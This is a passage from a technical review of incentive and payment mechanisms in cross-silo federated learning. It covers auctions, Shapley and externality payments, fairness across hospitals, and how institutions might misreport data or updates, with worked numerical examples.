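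With pricing, the server sets a price and each silo decides how often to take part. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2023) models a silo that joins a round with probability q as receiving P × q and bearing a cost of c × q². If the silo has no use for the trained model, its best choice is q = P/(2c). With c = 50 and a price of 60, it would join 60% of the rounds.

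A silo that joins rarely would normally have too little influence on the model, so the server divides each update by the silo's probability of joining. An update from a silo that joins a quarter of the rounds therefore gets four times the weight. This weighting makes training noisier. Luo and colleagues find that the server should therefore offer higher prices to silos with higher costs, which would otherwise seldom take part. A silo that values the model highly gets a lower price and may even have to pay the server.

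They tested the method on 40 small computers, with a laptop as the server. On handwritten digits, it reached the same accuracy as a single price for everyone in 69% less time, with the same budget. The setting was cross-device, and the server knew each client's costs and how much it valued the model. Hospitals would be more reluctant to reveal either, but payments in both directions suit them well because the members that gain most can help pay for the others.

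### What an auction costs

An auction lets the server find out what payment silos want without knowing their costs. *BARA* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a reverse auction for cross-silo training, in which each silo states the payment it wants for one round. The server ranks the silos by data quality divided by bid and admits those at the top. If the data are equally good, the server takes the lowest bids and pays every winner the lowest losing bid. A winner therefore can't raise its payment by bidding higher, which encourages honest bids.

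Suppose ten equally good silos bid between 0.5 and 1.5 per round, with all values equally likely. On average, the k-th lowest bid is 0.5 + k/11. If the server admits n silos, each receives the next bid up, so 100 rounds cost

100 × n × (0.5 + (n + 1)/11)

| Silos admitted | Payment per silo per round | Cost of 100 rounds | Extra cost of the last silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 68 | 68 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 259 | 105 |
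| 5 | 1.05 | 523 | 141 |
| 7 | 1.23 | 859 | 177 |
| 9 | 1.41 | 1,268 | 214 |

Admitting nine silos instead of five costs more than twice as much. The ninth silo bids 1.32 on average, so paying it its bid would cost 132 over 100 rounds. But admitting it raises the payment to every silo, because the tenth bid now sets the price. The other eight receive 73 more in total, and the ninth receives 9 more than its bid.

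The server can never buy all ten silos in this auction, because the payment depends on a losing bid. Losing one phone among thousands hardly matters, but a federation can't easily replace a hospital. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, every client draws a new bid each round, so a different client may lose each time. Real hospitals' costs change slowly, so the same one would probably lose every round, leaving its patients' data out of the model. If the server knows that no silo will ask for more than 1.5, it can offer every silo that amount. All ten would then join for 1,500, 232 more than the auction pays for nine.

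Yang and colleagues focus on how to spread a budget over the training rounds. With a budget of 523, the server could pay for about 767 rounds with one silo, 100 rounds with five, or about 41 rounds with nine, but nobody knows in advance which gives the best model. Their method, BARA, tries random numbers of participants for the first 40 rounds, records how much the accuracy improves, and uses a statistical model of these results to choose the number for each later round. In tests with 20 clients, they added BARA to FAIR, an earlier auction method that spends the same amount every round. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points on each of three image datasets and by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100.

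### When nobody is there to pay

These schemes all need someone with a budget. A company that trains a typing model on its customers' phones has one, and so might a health agency. But in many cross-silo projects, only the members want the model. Tang, Peng and Wong (2024), in *A Blockchain-Empowered Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, argue that the usual auctions, prices and contracts do not fit such projects. They describe the global model as a public good, because the server sends it to every member and one member's use doesn't reduce another's.

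One proposed mechanism has the organisations pay each other. Each announces a payment rate and how many training rounds it wants, and the number of rounds is the average of the requests. In each round, an organisation receives the rate announced by the next organisation on a circular list, minus the rate announced by the one after that. If the result is negative, it pays that amount. For example, if three organisations announce rates of 5, 2 and 4, the first pays 2 per round, the second pays 1 and the third receives 3. The payments add up to zero, and an organisation's announced rate doesn't affect its own payment per round.

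Tang and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium has the number of rounds that maximizes social welfare. Once the rates are fixed, no organisation gains by working more slowly than agreed. This is partly because a round lasts until the slowest member finishes, so a member that saves on computing also delays its own model. The argument doesn't apply to data, because a hospital that trains on fewer records finishes sooner. Their condition for individual rationality is also the older, weaker one, which requires only that utility be at least zero.

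The organisations can reach the equilibrium without revealing their costs by exchanging messages through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member controls. In a test this took tens of minutes, which is short compared with training that lasts days. Competitors that don't trust each other or a common server could use this method, but each would need its own budget.

### When better models are not enough

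Where payments are impossible or unwelcome, the server has to use the model itself as the reward. This has limits even in the three-hospital example. A hospital has a utility of 0.603 on its own, so it would never label more than 39.7 records for the federation, even in return for a perfect model. Wu and colleagues mention the same tension, that a silo can keep contributing but its model's accuracy cannot keep rising.

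Degrading a model may also be unacceptable in medicine. Under accuracy shaping, a hospital that contributes 20 records receives a model with an accuracy of 0.803, although the server has one with 0.888. That is about 85 more wrong predictions per 1,000 patients, which the server could have avoided by sharing the better model. This never happens if every hospital can supply 29 records. But a hospital that has seen only 20 cases of a rare disease can't supply 29, even if it wants to, and its patients would get the less accurate predictions. Karimireddy and colleagues themselves note that each error by a diagnostic model may cause significant suffering. A doctor or an ethics committee would find it hard to defend a rule that deliberately withholds a better model.

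The threat also fails if members can pass on their copies. Suppose one of the three hospitals contributes nothing, and the other two follow the accuracy-shaping rule and label 26 records each. Their model has an accuracy of 0.863, but neither is better off than it would be alone, so either would have reason to sell a copy for a small fee. The buyer would have a utility of almost 0.863, compared with 0.603 if it trained alone, and after a few such deals nobody would want to label records. A contract can forbid members from sharing the model, but someone has to detect violations, and hospitals in the same group or with the same software supplier would have many opportunities to share it.

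Yashwanth and colleagues' FedUCA offers silos influence over a shared model instead of giving each silo a different model. Each silo subtracts its own update from the global model, mixes it back in at various weights and tests each mixture on held-out records. It sends the server a curve of its accuracy at each weight, along with the lowest accuracy it would accept. The server looks for the weights that leave the smallest total shortfall from these minimums. If no silo would accept the result, the server picks one at random and gives it enough weight to stay, so that training can continue.

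Everyone receives the same model, so the server doesn't knowingly give any patient a worse one. But giving one hospital more influence leaves the others with less. The weights also depend on what a silo needs to stay, not on what it has contributed, so a silo with little data and high demands could receive a large weight.

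## Does a fair federation keep its members, and what does it cost in model quality?

A federation can be fair and still lose members, although researchers often expect fairness to keep it together. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, a survey by Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), warns that unfair treatment breeds distrust and discourages clients from taking part. But researchers use the word "fairness" for different aims. Some want similar accuracy for all silos, which the survey lists as performance distribution fairness. Others want contribution fairness, in which rewards are in line with what each silo supplied. Murhekar and colleagues want reciprocal fairness, in which each silo's total benefit equals its Shapley value. None of these aims takes into account what a silo could achieve alone, so a silo may leave even when they are met.

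### Similar accuracy for every silo

In the opening example, hospitals A, B and C estimate the average length of stay from 600, 300 and 100 records. Under FedAvg, C's expected squared error is almost eight times A's. To protect the worst-off hospital, the server could choose the weights that minimize the largest error. Those weights are 0.65 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.28 for C, and they move the shared estimate from 5.98 days to about 6.1, halfway between the true averages of B and C.

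| Hospital | Error alone | Error with FedAvg | Error with the smallest possible worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0417 | 0.0254 | 0.0480 |
| B | 0.0833 | 0.0574 | 0.1280 |
| C | 0.2500 | 0.2014 | 0.1280 |

The largest error falls by more than a third, but A and B would now do better training alone. If joining costs nothing, all three hospitals would stay with the FedAvg model, whose errors are less equal, but only C would stay with the more equal model.

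*Can Fair Federated Learning reduce the need for Personalisation?* (2023) reports the same pattern on handwritten characters. The researchers tested q-FFL, which satisfied few clients in the MaxFL experiments, and TERM, which also gives more influence to clients with high losses. Both improved the average margin over the clients' own models, but they more than doubled the number of clients whose own model was better than the shared one. All of those clients had accurate local models. The researchers suspect that focusing on high losses harms clients that can train well alone, though they tried only a limited range of settings.

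As in the opening example, clients with a lot of data can tolerate less of such a loss. *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) gives a more general result. For a client with more records than the model has parameters, it guarantees a gain only while the differences between clients stay below a limit proportional to 1/√n, where n is the client's number of records. For a hospital with four times as many records, the guarantee therefore holds only up to half the difference.

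A federation can even out accuracy across clients with little loss in mean accuracy. *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026) describes a rule for how long each client trains in a round. The rule raises accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients and lowers mean accuracy by at most one point, though the best-served clients may lose slightly. Whether they would accept that loss depends on how much they gain by joining. In the prostate-cancer study, hospitals gained only 0.002 in AUROC on average by joining, so a slight loss could make some of them leave.

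### Rewards in proportion to contribution

Money can reward a large contributor without changing anyone's model. Travadi, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness Dynamics in Federated Learning*, pool the members' profits and divide them:

payoff of a silo = (its contribution / all contributions) × (total value of the model to the members − total costs)

A silo that has earned more than its payoff pays the difference to the others, so the payments add up to zero. A silo's contribution can be measured by its number of records, the performance lost without it, or its Shapley value.

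Suppose the shared model is worth 60,000 euros after costs to each of three hospitals, and their contributions are 70%, 20% and 10%. Dividing the total of 180,000 euros in proportion to contribution gives them 126,000, 36,000 and 18,000 euros. The smallest contributor has to give up 42,000 of its 60,000 euros. If it could earn 30,000 euros with its own model, it will leave, even though it profits from the federation and the division is proportional to contribution.

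Travadi and colleagues also remove low contributors. They reason that total profit is highest if the server keeps only members whose own gain in a round covers their own cost. A removed silo cannot return. This rule ignores how a silo's data benefit the others. In the opening example, it would remove A, whose costs exceeded its own gain, although B and C had no reason to stay without A. Travadi and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing profit can conflict with fair selection, and they include both aims in the objective they use to decide who stays.

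Letting participants choose their partners avoids some of these conflicts. In *CYCle* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025), participants exchange models directly instead of sharing a single global one. In the paper's experiments, every participant gained fairly from collaboration, even when their data were very different.

### Paying each silo its Shapley value

Murhekar and colleagues set the payment so that each silo's total benefit is its Shapley value:

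payment = Shapley value − performance of the shared model for that silo

A negative payment means the silo pays. After the payment, a silo's utility is its Shapley value minus its costs. The payments sum to zero because the silos' Shapley values sum to their total performance.

Hospitals no longer gain from free-riding, because a hospital that contributes nothing has a Shapley value of zero and has to pay the full value of the model it receives. However, the rule also gives hospitals an incentive to contribute too much.

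The earlier example of three hospitals with equally useful records shows why. Each record costs 0.01 to label, and a model trained on S records has an accuracy of 1 − 1/√(S + 1). Social welfare is highest when each hospital labels 9.1 records, because one more record would then be worth 0.01 to the three hospitals together, which equals its labeling cost.

The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the three hospitals can join. A hospital joins first in a third of them. The pool then holds only its own 9.1 records, and one more is worth 0.047 to the three hospitals. One more record is worth 0.018 if the hospital joins second and 0.010 if it joins last. The hospital is therefore credited with the average, 0.025, for a record that costs 0.010, and it keeps labelling until the average falls to 0.010, at 17.4 records.

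| Arrangement | Records per hospital | Accuracy | Utility of each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 12.6 | 0.729 | 0.603 |
| One shared model, no payments, costs split equally | 4.2 | 0.729 | 0.687 |
| Shapley payments | 17.4 | 0.863 | 0.689 |
| Highest social welfare | 9.1 | 0.812 | 0.721 |

No hospital pays or receives money in this equilibrium, because the hospitals are identical and each one's Shapley value equals the accuracy it receives. The payment rule works by making it costly to contribute less.

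Alkarmi and colleagues prove that Shapley payments can lead silos to contribute too much data. When returns diminish, no silo's data harm another's model, and every silo contributes some but not all of its data, the equilibrium never maximizes social welfare, and at least one silo contributes more than the welfare-maximizing amount. In their simulations with identical silos, the excess was larger when performance rose faster with data. Murhekar and colleagues found in experiments that Shapley payments were fairer and more efficient than the alternatives they compared. The two results are compatible because Shapley payments can outperform those alternatives without maximizing welfare.

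In this example, the fair rule produces a better model than the rule that maximizes welfare, but it requires the hospitals to label more data. A health agency that wants the most accurate model would prefer Shapley payments, while hospitals that run the federation for their own benefit would not.

### When a silo's data help only itself

If the silos are alike, Shapley payments satisfy individual rationality. With three hospitals, each joins first in a third of the possible orders, and its records then help all three. Those orders alone give it as much credit as its records would be worth to it if it worked alone, and the other orders add to that.

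The argument fails when silos differ in how useful their data are to each other. Suppose hospital C protects its patients by adding so much noise to its updates that they are useless to A and B. C can still use its own records without noise, and A's and B's records are fully useful to everyone. With the same costs as before, A and B each label about 20.3 records in equilibrium and C labels 6.4.

C receives a model with an accuracy of 0.856, but its Shapley value is only 0.223. If C joins first, its records raise accuracy by 0.631. If it joins second or last, A or B has already supplied most of what it needs, and its records add only 0.026 or 0.011, respectively. C therefore has to pay the difference, 0.633, for the model. After labelling costs, its utility is 0.159, compared with 0.603 if it trains alone.

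Reciprocity is perfect in this example because each hospital gets back exactly what it contributed. The older condition, that each hospital's utility be at least zero, also holds. But C will leave, and A and B will lose the payments that raised their utility to about 0.96 each.

Alkarmi and colleagues simulated three silos and varied how useful two of them were to each other. Under Shapley payments, some silos had a reason to leave even when each silo's data helped the others.

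### Charging each silo for the data it uses

Alkarmi and colleagues compare Shapley payments with the externality mechanism, a rule from the economics of public goods. An externality is an effect of one party's choice on others. Here it is the benefit that one silo's records bring to the rest. The payment in equilibrium is

payment = the silo's labelling costs − (value to the silo of one more record × useful records it receives)

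The useful records include the silo's own, and a record that is half as relevant to the silo counts as half a record. Each silo is reimbursed for its costs and pays for all the data behind its model, at a price per record equal to what the last record is worth to it. The contributions maximize social welfare, and the payments add up to zero.

In the example with noisy updates, welfare is highest if A and B label 13.6 records each and C labels none. One more record would be worth 0.0033 to each hospital, so each is charged 0.091 for the 27.2 records. C pays that amount, while A and B each get back their labelling costs of 0.136 and so receive 0.045 overall. All three end up with a utility of 0.721.

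This rule keeps every silo in. A hospital working alone would label records until the last one was worth what it cost. In the federation, the last record's cost equals its value to all the silos together, so its value to the hospital that labels it is at most that cost. The hospital therefore has at least as much useful data as it would alone, and it pays no more per record than its own labelling cost.

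The proof assumes that no silo's data harms another's model and that each silo's data is useful to at least three silos, counting itself, which rules out a federation of two. It also assumes that every silo contributes some of its data but not all. C's zero contribution in the example falls just outside the proof, although the formula still works. A hospital that has only forty cases of a rare disease and contributes all of them also falls outside it.

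The prices are also harder to set than they look from the formula, because they depend on how much each silo benefits. In the full mechanism, each silo proposes a contribution for every member and a price for every member's data, and the server combines the proposals so that no silo can influence the prices it faces. Alkarmi and colleagues calculated the mechanism's equilibrium directly in their simulations and have not yet designed an algorithm that lets silos reach it step by step.

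### What the efficient rule does to reciprocity

Alkarmi and colleagues measure reciprocity as a silo's total benefit divided by its Shapley value, and they score a mechanism by the ratio for its worst-off silo. No budget-balanced mechanism can score above 1, because one silo can get more than its share only if another gets less.

| How useful the silos' data are to each other | Shapley payments | Externality payments | Silos 1, 2 and 3 under externality payments |
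|---|---|---|---|
| All equally useful | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 |
| Unequal, all helpful | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.995, 1.390, 0.801 |
| Unequal, one harmful link | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.915, 3.375, 0.678 |

In the second case, silo 3's data were three times as useful to silo 2 as silo 2's own, yet silo 3 received only 80% of its Shapley value while silo 2 received 139%. Silo 3 is still better off than it would be alone, but a hospital's board may object to an arrangement that gives another member more than its share. The model leaves out that objection because it assumes each silo cares only about its own utility.

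In the earlier test with handwritten digits, some of the three silos would have done better alone than in the federation with Shapley payments when each image cost 0.01, even though their data were alike and the theory guarantees that identical silos gain from joining. At that cost, Shapley payments gave slightly higher accuracy and externality payments gave higher welfare. The two rules gave similar results when an image cost 0.001.

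The simulation's setup may explain the departures. Under Shapley payments, the silos adjusted their contributions over 50 rounds, using Shapley values estimated from 300 random orders, so they may never have reached the equilibrium that the proof covers. Each silo also began with 150 images, which at 0.01 apiece cost 1.5, more than a perfect model is worth if accuracy runs from 0 to 1. The externality rule had an easier test because the silos did not have to find the equilibrium themselves. The researchers found the contributions by trying different amounts and training a model for each.

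### When a silo's data harm the others

Hospitals that follow different clinical protocols can make each other's models worse. Alkarmi and colleagues add up how much one more record from a silo would change the performance of all the others. With externality payments, and under conditions similar to those above, the silo gains from staying exactly when this sum is zero or more. If the sum is negative, the welfare-maximizing plan has the silo contribute so little that it ends up with less useful data than it would have alone, which gives it a reason to leave.

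Shapley payments and externality payments differ in how much a silo must help the others for it to stay. In a test with four silos, the researchers varied how much one silo helped or harmed the other three. When the others' data harmed that silo, Shapley payments compensated it, and it stayed even if it mildly harmed them. When it benefited from the others, it had to pay, and it stayed only if its own data were clearly useful to them. Under externality payments, the threshold was always zero, the point between harming the others and helping them.

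Both rules require knowing how useful each silo's data are to every other silo. A children's hospital among adult hospitals could look harmful simply because its patients are different, but if it left, the model would work less well for children. The calculation includes that loss only if a member of the federation treats children.

### How participation-driven weights bias the model

A server can keep silos without paying them by changing their aggregation weights, but it then trains the model for a different objective from its original one. Yashwanth and colleagues say their method, FedUCA, is not an unbiased variant of FedAvg. It follows the target objective less closely to increase participation.

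Their convergence analysis shows where this bias enters. It bounds the average squared length of the target objective's gradient, which would be zero at a point where no small change improves the model. The bound has five parts:

- one for the distance from the starting model, which shrinks as the number of rounds grows
- one for the difference between the weights used and the target weights
- one for the randomness of training on small batches
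- one for the drift caused by several local training steps and by old updates
- one for silos that stay away and for differences between the silos' data

More rounds of training do not remove the second and fifth parts. FedUCA therefore ends up near a solution to the target objective, at a distance that depends partly on how much the server changes the weights.

The difference between the weights is the sum of the squared gaps between each silo's actual weight and its target, which is 1/N for N silos. In each round, the server prepares n alternative sets of weights and mixes them in random proportions. Each silo's weight, averaged over the n sets, must be 1/N. A number δ controls the mixing. When δ is large, the proportions are almost equal and so are the silos' weights. When δ is small, one set dominates. Yashwanth and colleagues prove that the expected difference is at most

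(n − 1) / [N × (nδ + 1)]

With their defaults of n = 5 and δ = 0.5, and with N = 10 silos, this is 4 / (10 × 3.5) ≈ 0.11.

Without the random mixing, the difference is only guaranteed to be at most (n − 1)/N = 0.4. Its plotted square root peaked near 0.25, well below the corresponding ceiling of 0.63. That is still a considerable distance, which would arise, for example, if five of the ten silos each had a weight of 0.18 and the other five had 0.02. The gap grew over roughly the first 30 rounds, as the silos' models moved apart and the server had to change the weights more to keep the silos in the federation.

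The bound shows the direction of the bias, but it is too loose to show whether the bias lowers accuracy by one point or twenty. It multiplies the difference by 12KNG/S, where S is the smallest number of silos that take part in a round, G is an assumed upper limit on the squared length of any silo's gradient, and K is a constant. The proof requires K to be at least S/2, so the multiplier is at least 6NG, or 60G for ten silos. A difference of 0.11 then adds almost 7G to the bound. But if no silo's gradient has a squared length above G, neither does the average of their gradients, so the bound holds however badly training goes.

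The formula measures the distance from equal weights, but FedAvg usually weights silos by their number of records. For the three hospitals with 600, 300 and 100 records, the two sets of weights differ by 0.13 on this measure. A server that counts every patient equally would therefore have a bias under this formula even if it never adjusted the weights to keep a member.

### Bending the weights or losing the silo

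The case for accepting this bias is that departures also change the weights, since a silo that leaves for good has a weight of zero. If five of ten equal silos leave and the rest share the weight equally, the squared distance from the target weights is 0.10. If nine leave, it is 0.90. FedUCA's measured peak of 0.25 is about 0.06 when squared, the same as losing just under four of the ten silos. Adjusting the weights therefore causes less distortion than it avoids if it prevents four or more departures, but not if it prevents only one or two.

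In the FedUCA experiments, the server kept using each absent silo's last update, both for FedUCA and for the methods it was compared with. Absent silos therefore still had some influence, but through increasingly outdated updates.

Most of FedUCA's advantage over FedAvg in participation seems to come from something other than unequal weights. On CIFAR-10, FedUCA's participation was about 35% at δ = 0.01, 54% at δ = 1 and 49% at δ = 1,000. At δ = 1,000, the mixing makes the silos' weights almost exactly equal, except in rounds when the server falls back on favouring one silo. FedAvg also used equal weights, but only 11% of silos took part. FedUCA's silos decide using a slightly optimistic prediction, but this cannot explain all of the advantage, since 40% still took part when they checked the actual model.

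Accuracy did not follow participation closely either. When the server could freely choose a single set of weights, 29% of silos took part and the model reached 63.8% accuracy. With five sets, 53% took part and accuracy was 66.9%.

Yashwanth and colleagues also tested FedAvg with silos required to participate for the first five rounds and free to refuse afterwards. In another test, every method used the same participation threshold, a blend of the accuracies of the silo's own model and the global model. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the participation rate in brackets where reported.

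| Silos' training data | Threshold | FedAvg | FedAvg, five compulsory rounds | FedUCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More uneven | Each method's own | 16.6% (11%) | 47.7% | 66.9% (53%) |
| More uneven | Same for all | 25.7% (26%) | 47.1% (43%) | 48.1% (44%) |
| Less uneven | Each method's own | 18.3% (9%) | 51.6% | 71.9% (51%) |
| Less uneven | Same for all | 16.3% (2%) | 47.7% (5%) | 67.0% (33%) |

Five compulsory rounds raised FedAvg's accuracy by 21 to 33 points, so much of the lost accuracy comes from silos rejecting a poor early model. An institution that has signed a contract for a minimum period would stay through those rounds anyway. When all silos had the same threshold, FedAvg with compulsory rounds matched FedUCA on the more uneven data, within the variation between runs, but was still 19 points behind on the less uneven data.

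These results support the argument that an unbiased objective is of little use once most silos have stopped contributing. But none of the comparisons includes a model that all the silos trained in every round, so it is unclear how much accuracy FedUCA gives up by adjusting the weights to keep its members, or whether a federation that could keep them by contract or payment should leave the weights alone.

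## Can an institution gain by misreporting?

Under most of the methods described so far, an institution can gain by misreporting because the server never has access to the records behind its report.

| What the silo reports | Where it matters | What a false report can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Its threshold or utility curve | FedUCA | A larger aggregation weight |
| Its aggregation weight | MaxFL | More influence on the model |
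| Its costs | Contracts, auctions, side payments | A higher payment |
| Its data | Accuracy shaping, Shapley payments | A better model or more money |
| Its model update | Every method | A global model closer to its own needs |

The auctions and contract menus described earlier deal with institutions that misreport their costs. An institution can also misreport its data, most simply by copying records. In the accuracy-shaping example, each of three hospitals must supply 29.1 records to receive the full model. A hospital could label five records and send each six times, so that it appears to have 30. If the copies do no harm, it receives a model with an accuracy of 0.875 and pays 0.05 for labelling. Its utility is 0.825, compared with 0.603 if it follows the rule honestly.

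### When every silo asks for more

Yashwanth and colleagues assume that silos report their thresholds and accuracy curves to FedUCA truthfully. They also ran a test on CIFAR-10 in which all ten silos raised their thresholds.

| Increase in every silo's threshold | Participation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 66.9% |
| 5% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 10.8% |

An accuracy of 10.8% is close to guessing among the ten categories. FedUCA's fallback rule should keep at least one silo, or 10% participation, in every round. Participation fell far below that, presumably because no weight could give most silos what they demanded.

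Yashwanth and colleagues argue that if one silo can gain by inflating its report, every rational silo will do the same, the federation will collapse and nobody will benefit. They explicitly do not claim that honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do, and leave a formal guarantee to future work.

Each silo decides alone, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium only if no silo gains by inflating its threshold while the others report truthfully. The collapse does not show whether this holds. To test it, the researchers would have to inflate one silo's threshold while keeping the other nine honest, and compare that silo's accuracy before and after.

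The silos in the test also applied the inflated thresholds to their own decisions, refusing any model that fell short. A lying silo would report an inflated threshold but still accept any model that met its true one. The test therefore measures what happens when silos become harder to satisfy.

### One hospital that asks for more

A small game shows what a single lie can achieve. Hospitals A and B use a simplified FedUCA with one set of weights per round. Each hospital's accuracy, in percent, depends on its own weight r:

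accuracy = 84 − 40 × (r − 0.7)²

At a weight of 1, a hospital has only its own model, and that model's accuracy of 80.4% is the hospital's true threshold. The server looks for weights that meet both reported thresholds. If several do, it chooses the most equal weights.

When both hospitals are honest, each has a weight of 0.5 and an accuracy of 82.4%. If A instead reports a threshold of 83.5%, the server has to raise A's weight to 0.588, which leaves B with 0.412. B's accuracy drops to 80.7%, but that is still better than training alone, so B stays.

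| Reports | A's accuracy (%) | B's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 82.4 | 82.4 |
| Only A asks for 83.5% | 83.5 | 80.7 |
| Both ask for 83.5% but accept any model better than their own | 82.4 | 82.4 |
| Both ask for 83.5% and refuse anything less | 80.4 | 80.4 |

Both hospitals being honest is not an equilibrium, since either gains 1.1 points by inflating alone. If the hospitals are bluffing, each does better by inflating whatever the other does, so both inflate and get the same result as if both had been honest. If they stand by their demands, there are two equilibria, and in each only one hospital inflates. The other stays honest because it gets 80.7%, compared with 80.4% if the federation collapsed. The collapse in the FedUCA test corresponds to the last row of the table, and a hospital that expected the other to inflate would avoid it by being honest.

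A's lie is less than 4% of its threshold. Checking thresholds would not be enough to stop it, because the server only compares the threshold with the reported curve. A could get the same result by reporting its true threshold and a curve 3.1 points too low.

A has to guess how much B will tolerate. If A asks for 84%, the server moves A's weight to about 0.605, B's accuracy falls just below 80.4% and B refuses. A is then left with its own model.

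### A weight the silo sets itself

Each silo computes its own MaxFL weight, so it could send the maximum, 0.25, in every round. A silo that the model already serves well, with a loss 3 below its threshold, has an honest weight of 0.045, so lying would increase its weight more than fivefold.

This can backfire if the silo's data are very different from the others'. In the earlier example, three hospitals have average stays of 6.0, 6.4 and 11.0 days, and MaxFL gives the third almost no weight. If the third hospital reports 0.25, the next shared estimate is 9.3 days instead of 6.3, and the one after that is almost 11. The other two would then leave, and the third would end up with only its own average. A hospital whose data resemble the others' has more to gain from misreporting, because the others are likely to stay.

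Cho and colleagues tested MaxFL against a different kind of dishonesty, where 5% or 10% of clients reported inflated losses and added random noise to their updates. With 10% of such clients, MaxFL's accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.4% on clothing pictures and from 57.3% to 52.7% on handwritten characters. MW-Fed, one of the methods compared earlier, fell from 44.4% to 17.2% on the clothing pictures.

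MaxFL gives almost no weight to a silo that inflates its loss, but it would give the maximum weight to one that claimed a loss exactly at its threshold. The test did not include such a silo. The server could compute the weight itself from each silo's reported loss and threshold, but a silo can misstate those just as easily.

### Exaggerated updates

A silo can also send a false update. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024) show in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that differences in data alone can give silos a reason to do this, even if they are not competitors and care only about accuracy on their own data.

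In one of their examples, four clients train a model with a single parameter, and the values that suit them best are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. The loss of the client at 2 rises three times as steeply as the others', so training settles at 1.25 when every client reports honestly. If the client at 0 triples its updates, training settles at about 0.94. That client's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the loss of the client at 2 rises from 3.69 to 5.39 and the average loss from 2.47 to 2.62.

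An institution can gain by exaggerating its updates without driving the others away. Suppose three hospitals have 100 records each, true average stays of 6.0, 6.1 and 6.5 days, and the usual standard deviation of five days. The server weights them equally, but hospital C, which has the longest stays, triples its updates. This gives C an effective weight of 0.6 and moves the expected shared estimate from 6.2 to 6.32 days, closer to C's own average.

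| Hospital | Expected squared error alone | With honest updates | When C triples its updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | 0.123 | 0.212 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.093 | 0.158 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.142 |

C gains, while A and B lose much of their benefit but still do better than they would alone. C's error would be lowest if it multiplied its updates by about 2.6, so tripling them is close to its best lie.

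*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives a general formula for participants that estimate an average together. If one of N participants multiplies its updates by a, the distance between the shared estimate and that participant's own average shrinks, over many rounds, to N / (a + N − 1) of what it would be under honest reporting. With three hospitals and a factor of 3, the distance falls to 60%, as in the example (0.3 days becomes 0.18). With 30 hospitals, it falls only to 94%. A single exaggerating silo therefore matters most in the small federations that are typical of cross-silo projects.

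### Charging for large updates

Chakarov and colleagues propose a payment in every round:

payment = price × (squared length of the silo's update − average squared length of the others' updates)

A silo with a negative payment receives money. The payments add up to zero, and the server can calculate them from the updates it already has.

The payment grows with the square of the update's length, whereas the benefit of pulling the model closer grows at most in proportion to the distance. A large exaggeration therefore costs a silo more than it gains, but a tiny one may still benefit it, so the guarantee is only approximate. If all the other silos are honest, a silo's best update differs from its true one by at most a small amount ε, and lying raises its utility by at most an amount proportional to ε. A smaller ε requires a higher price.

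The rule does not distinguish an exaggerated update from an honest one that is large because the silo's data are unusual. In the three-hospital example, once the shared estimate is at 6.2 days, the gradients of A, B and C have lengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. C, though honest, pays 0.26 times the price in that round, and would pay 3.14 times the price if it tripled its update. C's data differ most from the average, so it already gains least from joining, and the payment could push it below its threshold. Chakarov and colleagues bound what an honest silo pays, and the bound rises with the differences between silos, but they don't show that every silo would still want to take part.

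The guarantee also covers only silos that enlarge their updates or add noise. A silo that sends a zero-length update contributes nothing, but it receives money under the formula because everyone else's update is longer. A server that used this rule would need another way to stop free-riding.

The limit on how much an institution can gain by lying depends on how many training rounds remain. It depends on the square root of a product that has one factor for each remaining round. With small training steps, each factor is close to 2, so twenty more rounds can multiply the limit by about a thousand. The server can offset this by choosing a smaller ε, but that raises the price. In their experiments, Chakarov and colleagues used a constant price instead of the one in the theorem.

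Those experiments had three clients, one of which multiplied its updates by up to 3 while the other two reported theirs honestly. The tasks were recognizing handwritten characters, predicting the next letter in Shakespeare and classifying tweets as positive or negative. Without payments, exaggerating helped the client on the first two tasks and made little difference on the tweets. With a high enough price, exaggerating lowered the client's utility on all three. The rule also worked with FedAvg and with a server that takes the median of the updates, although taking the median had already reduced the benefit of exaggerating.

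Chen and Wang argue that under earlier payment rules for federated learning, the total gain from lying grows without limit with more rounds. They propose payments between neighbouring participants in a network with no central server. Under their rule, the reward for lying shrinks to zero over time, the total gain stays finite, and the model still converges to the right solution. Their proofs require convex losses, which excludes neural networks, and they assume participants can exaggerate their updates or add noise but not shrink them.

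### Rewards that make honest data the best choice

Paying silos in proportion to their contribution gives them a reason to make it look larger. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines such rewards with an incentive to submit honest data. It uses Bayesian models, which start with probabilities for the possible parameter values and update them as data arrive.

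A trusted mediator keeps a set of test records that no silo has seen. The value of a dataset is

value = log(probability of the test records given the data) − log(probability of the test records before any data)

Data are valuable if they make the test records less surprising. Each silo receives its Shapley value, calculated from the values of all possible groups of silos.

The proof begins with a silo on its own. Suppose a hospital has seen six patients with a certain marker, and all six had the disease. If every disease rate was equally likely at the start, the model predicts a 7/8 chance, or 87.5%, that the next such patient has it. If the hospital submits each record three times, the model sees 18 cases and predicts 95%. The hospital's own best estimate is still 87.5%, so it expects these scores for one test patient:

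- honest: 0.875 × log 0.875 + 0.125 × log 0.125 = −0.377
- copied: 0.875 × log 0.95 + 0.125 × log 0.05 = −0.419

Copied data make the model overconfident, and the logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident predictions that are wrong. Any other false data that change the model's predictions also lower the score the hospital expects, because that score is highest when the predicted probabilities match what the hospital believes.

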